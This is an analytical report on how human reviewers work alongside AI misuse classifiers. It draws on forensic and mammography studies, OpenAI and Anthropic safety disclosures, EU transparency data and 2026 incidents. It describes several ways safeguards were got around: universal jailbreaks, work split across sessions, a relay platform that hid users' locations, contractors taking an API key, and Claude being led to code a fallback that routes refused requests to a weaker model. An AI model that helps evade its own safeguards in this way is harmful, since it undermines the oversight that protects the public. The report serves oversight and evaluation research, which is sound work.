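| Threshold and reviewer's standard | Real cases flagged | Real cases confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, usual standard | 80 | 68 | 46 |
| Low threshold, usual standard | 90 | 77 | 246 |
| Low threshold, stricter standard | 90 | 63 | 78 |
| Low threshold, looser standard | 90 | 84 | 619 |

A company would lower the threshold to catch more misuse. If the extra false alarms make the reviewer demand more evidence before she confirms misuse, the company catches less, because the additional real cases she dismisses outnumber the ten extra ones that the classifier flags. If the false alarms make her demand less evidence, the company catches more but punishes over 600 harmless users instead of 46. The company could not predict which would happen by testing the classifier alone, or by testing the reviewer on a queue with a different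 mix of real cases and false alarms.

Improving the classifier can also shift reviewers' standard for misuse, because with fewer false alarms, real misuse makes up more of the queue. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, people stopped calling some borderline dots blue. A reviewer who gets used to blatant cases might likewise start dismissing subtle ones she would have confirmed before.

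In these experiments people raised the false alarms themselves, whereas in a review queue a machine raises them. Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures found no clear effect of early machine errors, but it varied only three suggestions, and a reviewer may dismiss hundreds of flags in a week.

Feedback about mistakes seems to affect people's judgments more than the mistakes themselves. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which people screened mammograms with few cancers and received feedback that exaggerated how many they had missed. They became too ready to report cancer, the reverse of the usual effect. A company's feedback may well overstate false alarms instead, because appeals come only from users it has acted against. A reviewer who hears mainly about her false alarms has a reason to flag fewer cases, whatever her actual mix of errors.

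### The order of a list

Fingerprint examiners submit a mark from a crime scene to an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which searches a database and returns a list of prints ranked by similarity to the mark. An examiner typically compares the mark with the top 10 to 20 prints, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023).

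Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order in which a fingerprint system lists candidate prints affects the examiner's decision. They mixed altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who together received 3,680 lists of 15 prints each. When a list contained the true match, the researchers moved it to the top, near the top, near the bottom or to the bottom.

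The position of the true match in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. When they picked the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even if the true match was further down. The scores the system gave the matching prints made no difference. Hiding the scores but keeping the order would therefore not have reduced these examiners' errors.

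Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, found a similarly weak effect of scores on final decisions. They showed 149 online volunteers a photograph of a criminal and three possible matches, each with a randomly assigned confidence score. The volunteers rated the face with the highest score as most similar but were no more likely to identify that person as the criminal. But when the researchers randomly gave one of the three people a record of similar crimes, volunteers picked that person most often. An account's list of past flags could affect a misuse reviewer in the same way, even if the classifier's current verdict is hidden.

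Some fingerprint examiners want to remove the scores and shuffle the lists. Shuffling would slow examiners down, because the true match is usually at the top. Delay would do more harm in a misuse queue, where the case at the top may be an attack planned for tomorrow. A company could keep urgent cases first and shuffle the rest.

Neither remedy helps when the correct print is not on the list. A research brief from CSAFE (2025), a forensic science centre at Iowa State University, summarises a set of blind tests. When the system returned the correct print, the examiners made only two false negative errors, and they never matched a mark to the wrong person. Yet they concluded that 41% of the test marks had no match, although the correct print was always in the database. In all but two of these cases, the system had not returned the correct print. The examiners would have seemed almost perfect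 if they had been judged only on what the system showed them.

Gibb and Riemen explain that after a failed search, a fingerprint examiner can mark up the print's features differently and search again, which gives the system a new pattern to look for. A misuse reviewer could do something similar with a tool for searching past conversations by her own criteria, but she would first need some reason to suspect there was something to find.

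### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Despite these problems, letting a machine direct human attention can produce better results than the previous system. The best evidence is a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of the same software. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, so the trial tested the AI's selection and advice together.

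*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The later figures were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the trial a milestone.

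Some of the extra cancers might have stayed harmless for years, so finding more does not prove that fewer were missed. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. The final results, published in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*).

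That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. The result met that standard but did not show that AI-supported screening was better on this measure. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but the researchers present these differences as descriptive, not as statistical tests.

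Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The rise in the detection rate largely reflects the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its detection rate would still have been about 78%. The expert panel believes the extra detections were mostly worthwhile because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

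### A better pair that is not independent

MASAI shows that a human and a machine can depend on each other and still do better than two people working without the machine. An invented example, with totals close to the trial's, shows how. Suppose the AI gives a high score to 85% of cancers and a low score to the other 15%:

| | High score | Low score | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers | 85% | 15% | 100% |
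| Missed by two readers without AI | 22% | 50% | 26.2% |
| Missed with AI selection and advice | 12% | 60% | 19.2% |

The new arrangement misses fewer cancers overall because the AI helps with the large group it scores correctly. It misses more of the cancers the AI underrates, since these now get one reader instead of two, and a low score may reassure her. The dependence between human and AI errors has also grown. The reader's miss rates in the two groups differ by 48 percentage points, compared with 28 for the two readers without AI.

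The trial did not publish results in this form, so nobody can tell from its totals whether the radiologists did worse on cancers with low scores. There were probably many such cancers. In the study of the software, the version used in MASAI gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, but to 45% of interval cancers.

A machine can also add cases for people to review without removing any. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. This design brings human review much closer to independence from the AI, because a low score doesn't reduce the review a case gets. However,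 it doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading, which was a major benefit of MASAI.

### Opponents who adapt and answers that never arrive

In MASAI, at least one person read every mammogram, however low its score. Misuse review lacks this safeguard, since a conversation that scores below the classifier's threshold may have no human reader. If no one read the low-scoring mammograms in the example, the new arrangement would miss 25.2% of cancers instead of 19.2%, losing nearly all of its advantage over the old one.

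The remaining advantage depends on the machine giving a low score to few dangerous cases. In the example, if more than one in six dangerous cases get a low score and people never see them, the system does worse than two readers without AI. If one person still reads every case, as in MASAI, the system does worse only when the share exceeds one half. No AI company could have two people read every conversation, but the comparison shows how much the benefit of selection depends on the share of dangerous cases that the machine underrates.

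In cancer screening, the share of cancers that get low scores is fairly stable, because tumours do not adapt to the classifier. People who want help with a weapon can reword their requests, split them over several accounts or copy a method that worked for someone else. As they learn what the classifier misses, more of the dangerous cases get low scores, so a trial's results may be a poor guide to the share missed a few months later.

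The Swedish researchers could also count missed cancers, because most of those that grow eventually cause symptoms and doctors record them. A company has no similar record of what its classifier and reviewers miss, because a user who gets dangerous advice may never act on it, or may act on it without anyone tracing it to a chatbot. Even when a case is flagged, the company may never know for certain whether the reviewer was right. If a reviewer bans a man who seems to be planning an attack and no attack follows, the man may have been joking, given up, or gone to another company's chatbot.

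## What AI companies and platforms report about human review

A company can count the cases its reviewers read and the classifier verdicts they overrule, but few of these numbers are public. When OpenAI releases a major model, it publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The largest social media platforms must give the EU more detailed figures, but independent researchers have found many of these figures unreliable.

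### OpenAI's monitor and the human step

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, describes a two-stage monitor for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. A fast classifier checks the topic of every conversation and passes relevant ones to a second model, called a safety reasoner. This model compares the chatbot's answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

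In Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, classifiers also monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the answer.

All of this is automatic. A person may become involved later, when OpenAI decides how to act on an account. Accounts that reach a set level of risk in the monitoring systems may get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review". OpenAI does not explain which cases those are, how many there are or how often the reviewer's judgement differs from the automated result. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted professionals, or suspend or ban the account. It does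 not specify which of these steps need a person's approval.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. Astra was the first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework, yet OpenAI describes the human step in exactly the same words. The new safeguards are mostly automatic. For example, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and the monitors use more context for those accounts. A new monitor also watches for actions by Astra that the user did not ask for, and can pause the conversation. In some products, the user, not an OpenAI reviewer, then decides whether to resume.

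The safety reasoner reads a conversation and applies a written policy to it, as a first-line human reviewer does. OpenAI does not say whether the reasoner or the deeper automated review has replaced any staff, but both come before the first human decision.

### The published recall figures

OpenAI tested the complete two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6 on a set of dangerous conversations and reported its recall:

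| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed about 1 in 19 biology cases and almost 1 in 5 cyber cases. Later review can only add to those misses. Suppose the deeper automated review dismisses 5% of the real cyber cases it receives, and a human reviewer dismisses 15% of the rest. If OpenAI judged each exchange separately, it would act on 65% of the dangerous cyber exchanges. The share of dangerous accounts it acts on could be higher, because a persistent user gives the monitor many chances to flag the account.

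These figures do not show what share of real misuse the monitor catches in everyday traffic. The test set combines borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in real use. OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult, so the monitor may do better on ordinary misuse. But a person or an automated system had to notice the real conversations before OpenAI could include them. If earlier classifiers found most of them, the set contains too few of the cases that classifiers tend to miss. The investigators' conversations are probably the most informative part, since people may have found some of them without a classifier flagging them first.

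OpenAI does not define "overall", but the overall figure is higher than those for prompts and answers, so it probably counts a case as caught if the monitor flags either one. If so, and if all the figures come from the same cases, the two checks tend to miss the same cases. Independent checks would both miss 1.3% of the biology cases and 5.1% of the cyber cases, but the actual shares were 5.2% and 19.4%, about four times as high. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by less than one percentage point, which is not surprising because the same monitor makes both checks.

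OpenAI trains its models' refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two, so that they fail on different cases. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe answer to 5.7% of the most severe biology prompts. If the monitor independently missed 5.2% of those answers, only 0.3% of the prompts would get past both. But the two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI does not report how often both safeguards fail on the same prompt, which would show whether the separate training had worked. OpenAI also makes no claim about whether its human reviewers' errors are independent of the monitor's.

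An outside test gave a lower figure than OpenAI's 94.8%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose one set of biology requests that it thought a model should refuse and another that it considered harmless. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the first set and allowed 99% of the second, while Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. SecureBio may want models to refuse some requests that OpenAI's policy permits, so the 66.2% does not contradict OpenAI's figure, but the difference shows how much the result depends on who chooses the cases.

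In SecureBio's test, Astra caught more harmful requests than Sol but also refused almost five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI reports recall for its own monitor but no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot work out the monitor's precision or estimate how many harmless cases might reach reviewers. OpenAI does say that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. If those blocks also count towards an account's risk level, the review queue may have grown too.

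Recall on a fixed test is also a poor measure of how well safeguards work against users who adapt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and each time found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is a way around the safeguards that works for many different requests. The testers could see the safety reasoner's thinking and the classifiers' labels, which real attackers cannot see. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

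OpenAI chooses accounts for human review by their risk level in its monitoring systems, so a jailbreak that gets past the monitor may also keep the user's account from being reviewed. OpenAI also has automated systems that look for patterns across conversations, and these might still detect the user.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring disagreement because they include successful appeals. The company published the figures for the second half of 2025 in January (Anthropic, 2026) and updated them in July (Anthropic, 2026). The three rates in the table are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

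| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while successful appeals rose nearly 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned a larger share of people by mistake in 2026, become more willing to accept appeals, or ruled in 2026 on many appeals against 2025 bans. The mix of bans may also have changed. Anthropic can ban people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, as well as for misuse. A user wrongly accused of being in an unsupported region may find it easier to prove their case than one wrongly accused of planning a crime. Anthropic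 does not break down bans or appeals by reason.

The 10.6% covers only bans that users appealed, so it is not the error rate for all bans. Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026 if every other ban was correct, or about 1.2 million if the other bans were wrong just as often. The true figure is probably between the two, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers with many accounts. But some innocent people will open a new account or switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals.

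Appeals do not reveal misuse that went undetected, so Anthropic's 11.4 million account bans are consistent with a recall of 95% or 20%. The rise in bans could reflect more users, more misuse, a lower threshold or better detection.

Anthropic also does not say whether people or software decide bans and appeals. If software imposes the bans and people decide the appeals, the overturn rate measures how often people reverse the software's decisions in appealed cases. If software decides both, the rate measures how often one automated decision reverses another.

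It seems unlikely that people reviewed most of the accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 before the ban. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, and spending five minutes on each would take more than 650 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. At the same rate, the roughly 2,200 appeals a day would take only 23 people, so human review of every appeal is at least feasible.

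For child sexual abuse, Anthropic does break down its figures by detection method. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of these, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming. These numbers do not show how many reports a person checked first. But a similar breakdown of misuse bans into classifier flags, user reports and investigations would show how often Anthropic learns of a case independently of its classifiers.

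### What the standardised EU reports add

The Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms twice a year. The first reports in a standard, machine-readable format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features subject to the law. It describes two sources of cases, automated detection and user reports, but does not give the number of decisions made by people or by software. The report's detailed figures are in the EU's template, which Anthropic says does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

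The template suits social media better. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the EU's Transparency Database, to which platforms must send a separate explanation of each moderation decision. The eight platforms had sent 630 million explanations.

The platforms also had to state how well their automated moderation works. These are some of the figures they gave:

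| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when most content is harmless. Facebook's systems miss almost half of the content that breaks the rules, yet their accuracy rounds to 100%. If YouTube measured its three figures for user content on the same sample, about 1.1% of that content must have broken the rules. A system that never flagged anything would then also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have defined recall in an unusual way.

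The high recall figures need as much caution as the low ones. To measure recall, a platform must know how much violating content its systems missed. The figure will be too high if the platform looks only at posts that a classifier or a user has already flagged, or if the people who supply the correct answers have seen the classifier's decision, as in the earlier experiment with GPT-4's labels.

The platforms were supposed to report results separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would show where automated systems most need human help. Facebook and Instagram did, X covered seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

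### Did a person decide?

The EU figures don't reliably show even how many decisions people made, because platforms' reports often disagree with their entries in the database. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated, and its report is broadly consistent with that. But Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports and marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation but marked 99% of its decisions in the database as only partly automated.

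X marked almost all its database entries as involving no automation, but it had usually acted on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible for manual work. They rated the quality of each platform's data from 1 to 5, and X scored 1.0 for its database entries but 4.7 for its report. They suspect that different teams prepared the two.

Part of the problem is that platforms interpret "automated" differently. If a moderator removes one video and software then removes a thousand copies, a platform could count one human decision and a thousand automated ones, or 1,001 partly automated ones. AI companies would also need to decide how to count decisions that involve both people and software before their figures on human review meant much. If a model investigates an account and a person bans it with one click, the process is partly human, but calling it "human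 review" would overstate the person's role.

Even the totals differ. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database contains only about 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, and the database has 150,000. Facebook's totals are much closer, with 172 million reported and 184 million in the database.

The reports also show roughly how often a platform acts because someone outside it noticed a problem. Facebook took about one action after a notice of illegal content for every 1,100 it took on its own initiative. The ratio was about one to 2,700 on TikTok and one to 54 on X. These figures leave out actions that followed ordinary complaints about rule-breaking, unless the complaints were made through the procedure for illegal content. They also do not show whether a person or a machine handled the notice.

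Snapchat says that it does not use automation to review notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations officially recognised for their expertise in illegal content. This is the clearest example in the EU data of human review that begins without a classifier flag. Snapchat reported 407 actions after such notices (the database contains 390), compared with 20 million on its own initiative.

Moderator numbers are no easier to interpret. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators but did not explain what they do. Its 30 million actions in six months come to about 5,000 per moderator, but this does not measure workload, because software takes many of the actions alone and moderators also read posts that they leave up. Meta reported one pool of moderators for Facebook and Instagram, some of whom also handle content from outside the EU. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than total moderators.

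### What an outsider cannot find

Companies have reasons to keep some details of misuse review secret. The safeguards chapters in OpenAI's system cards summarize internal reports, and OpenAI says it leaves out information that could help attackers. A list of detection rules would clearly help them. An attacker might even use the average waiting time in the queue to estimate how long he has before anyone looks at his account. But it is hard to see how knowing what share of flags reviewers dismissed last year would help him, and a company could give more sensitive figures to an independent auditor in confidence.

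OpenAI has a way to examine conversations that no classifier has flagged. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, it took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data. It had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and software checked the new answers against OpenAI's policies. From this, OpenAI forecast, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's turns would break the harassment policy. The method measures bad answers rather than dangerous users, and OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. OpenAI has not published a comparable human review of unflagged conversations.

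The table lists the information an outsider would need to judge the human reviewers, and the closest equivalent in the system cards and Anthropic's published figures.

| Missing information | Why it matters | Closest information available |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases that people read | Without it, nobody can tell what share of flags gets any human judgement | OpenAI's phrase "in certain cases"; Anthropic's totals for bans and appeals |
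| What reviewers see | A score, label or summary can influence their decision | None |
| How often reviewers disagree with the classifier | A very low rate could mean an accurate classifier or reviewers who approve everything | Anthropic's overturn rate, which covers only contested bans and may not involve people |
| Time per case | A reviewer with one minute may read only the summary | None |
| Results of blind checks | Comparing decisions made with and without the verdict would reveal its influence | None |
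| Human reviews of unflagged traffic | They can reveal misuse that the classifier missed | OpenAI's random sample, which software labels |

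## Cases where human review worked, failed or never took place

Statistics on human review are scarce, but in 2026 companies and their critics made public enough detail about several cases to trace them from the classifier to the final decision. At Anthropic, one setting kept eleven months of traffic from reaching reviewers, and in another case a blocked request led investigators to a hidden service with dozens of users. OpenAI's system flagged an account, and the company banned the user but did not call the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

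### Eleven months without blocks or reviews

AI companies pay contractors to chat with their models and rate the answers. Anthropic's contractors do this on what the company calls human feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and had around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

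The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the system neither recorded flagged traffic nor passed it on for review. Staff could find dangerous conversations afterwards only by going back to the raw transcripts.

This was a common-cause failure, like the stuck sensor in the power plant example. Anthropic had a classifier to block dangerous answers and reviewers to investigate the accounts behind them, but one setting controlled both. The reviewers received no cases, so their judgement played no part in the failure. This failure did not meet the NRC's first condition for relying on an operator, which is that the operator's information must remain intact.

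A shared failure can matter a great deal even if it affects little of the traffic. Suppose a classifier normally misses 10% of dangerous requests, and investigators with their own ways of finding cases independently miss 20%. Then 2% get past both. If 1% of dangerous requests come through a channel where one setting has disabled both safeguards, the joint miss rate rises to almost 3%. About a third of those misses come from that channel, and they would remain however good the investigators were.

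The lack of flags from the platforms was a clue that something was wrong. Some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job is to test a model by asking it for dangerous things, so the platforms should have produced a steady supply of flags. A reviewer working through her queue would be unlikely to notice that one source of cases was missing, but someone who compared the number of flags from each platform might have noticed.

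Background checks on the contractors were a weak substitute. Outside vendors did the vetting, and many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

### Searching the old transcripts

To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those eleven months. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, and the remaining 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

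They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve peaceful or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is good evidence against widespread misuse and weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had selected, so they would not have seen a dangerous conversation that it rated harmless. Filters of this kind can discard many real problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes one that Anthropic uses when monitoring its own AI agents for misbehaviour. This second-stage filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold before researchers read roughly 50 cases a week, but in two instances it also removed most of the real problems.

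The red-teaming transcripts deserved more suspicion than they got. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have had excellent cover, because Anthropic paid red-teamers to ask for dangerous information. If ten of the 378 transcripts had come from such an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. A reviewer who read one of the ten might not have been able to tell it from an honest test.

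Despite the clean result, Anthropic wrote that the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely. It also corrected its first risk report, from February, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from very low to low.

Thezvi agrees that undiscovered gaps are the right concern, and adds that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them rather than fooled them. Recall measured with the classifier running can't be used to estimate how much misuse is caught in traffic where it was switched off. If 1% of real misuse comes through such a channel, a classifier with a measured recall of 95% has a true recall of about 94%, and the difference would not show up in the test results.

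People at Anthropic learned of another incident on the same platforms because an outsider reported it in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web, but the unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks. An earlier tip, or another independent way of learning about the problem, could have shortened that period by weeks, compared with at most 90 minutes for faster reviewers.

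### Five biology cases

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report from Anthropic's threat intelligence team, includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic withholds the names of countries and institutions. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant any harm.

| Research | What the classifier did | How the case came to light |
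|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests | A blocked request led to an investigation |
| An animal virus with pandemic potential | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones | Not stated |
| How a family of viruses evades immunity | Did not block a grant application about weakening a virus | Not stated |
| A collection of natural toxins and software to design new ones | Largely did not intervene, by design | Not stated |
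| Redesigned toxins for a national programme | Largely did not intervene, by design | Not stated |

The case with a known origin began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. By then the classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange, so reviewers had no dangerous answer left to stop. Anthropic's team still thought the combination of subject and institution was worrying enough to investigate further. If the company had seen review only as a check on the classifier's verdict, it could have confirmed the block and closed the case.

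They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It hid its users' locations by sending traffic through American servers, and it used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the conversations. The platform's developers had also built a fallback that sent another company's model the requests Claude would refuse.

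Of the five cases, this is the strongest example of people adding to what a classifier found. The investigators traced one flagged request to a whole service, rather than just confirming or dismissing it, and found users whose own conversations may never have been flagged. But they needed the first flag, and the investigation might not have begun if the scientist had described the project more innocently.

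Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The scientists could still reach Claude through partners that did not retain data. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described the changes as a loss of biological function.

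The platform's developers also added a test that sent requests Claude would normally reject to the service. The test failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. If the fallback works, Anthropic's classifier will block fewer of this group's requests and produce fewer flags like those that exposed the group.

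### When the classifier has no objection

In the other cases, the classifier was a less useful starting point for reviewers. The researcher working on the animal virus exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models over several weeks. Anthropic counts this as a partial success because the classifiers on its stronger models had pushed the researcher towards models that could do little more than clerical work. But a user who moves to a less protected model may also set off fewer flags, so reviewers would have to rely more on other ways of finding that user.

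In the third case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application proposed removing a gene to weaken a virus. Because of this stated aim, the classifier did not block the work, although the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen what that gene does.

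The two toxin projects went ahead largely without interference because Anthropic had designed the classifier to catch novices making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The people running these projects were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The classifier had not missed anything its policy covered, and its recall could have been 100% while both projects continued, so making it more accurate would not have helped. A human reviewer who received only its flags would have missed the projects too.

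Anthropic eventually banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region. That rule would not have applied to a scientist doing the same research in a country where Claude is available. In that case, reviewers would have had to decide whether the biology itself broke the rules, a much harder judgement when the stated purpose is a painkiller.

Anthropic does not explain how it found these four cases, so human investigators can't be credited with finding them independently of the classifier. In the grant application case, Anthropic traced logins to internet addresses shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. That link may have led investigators to the account, or they may have discovered the link afterwards.

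The same report attributes four of its six cases on conventional weapons to "internal investigations into suspected weapons development", but that phrase does not show whether a classifier prompted the investigations either, because an investigation can begin with a flag. In one of the four, content that the safeguards had flagged helped to link the user to Chinese research institutions. In another, a group in Yemen developing guided weapons hid its goals and split its work across many sessions so that none revealed the whole purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them. An investigator who can read the sessions together has an advantage in such a case, however she first learns of the group.

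### Searching by institution

Anthropic has also tried searching by the user's employer. It looked at 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

A search like this can find people whose conversations never set off a flag. It is also far more targeted than a random sample, because the names of institutions narrowed it to a few dozen projects.

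The search depends on linking accounts to institutions, which resellers and false identities make difficult. It would miss a lone attacker with no institution, and it cannot recover conversations that nobody stored. It also brings many ordinary scientists under scrutiny because of where they work.

Anthropic does not report how many of the 35 efforts its classifiers had already flagged, so it is unclear how many the search added. It also does not explain how much of the search people did and how much software did. Anthropic concluded from the cases that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses of advanced biology. It wants to offer the most capable services only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, and to keep enough data to investigate misuse.

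### The decision not to call the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, injured about two dozen others and then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and banned her. The company has said that it considered alerting the police at the time but did not, and that it contacted them after the shooting (The Associated Press, 2026). She had meanwhile opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

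The system flagged the case and the company considered referring it to the police, so it got further than any dangerous conversation on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The lawsuits concern what happened between those two steps.

The victims' families and other plaintiffs claim that the system flagged the account for gun violence and attack planning. They say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. According to the April complaint described by Michigan Public (2026), the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. The complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Lehane and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approve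 decisions about referrals.

According to the B.C. government's more general account (2026), safety teams flagged the violent prompts months before the attack, and the company's leaders did not notify the police.

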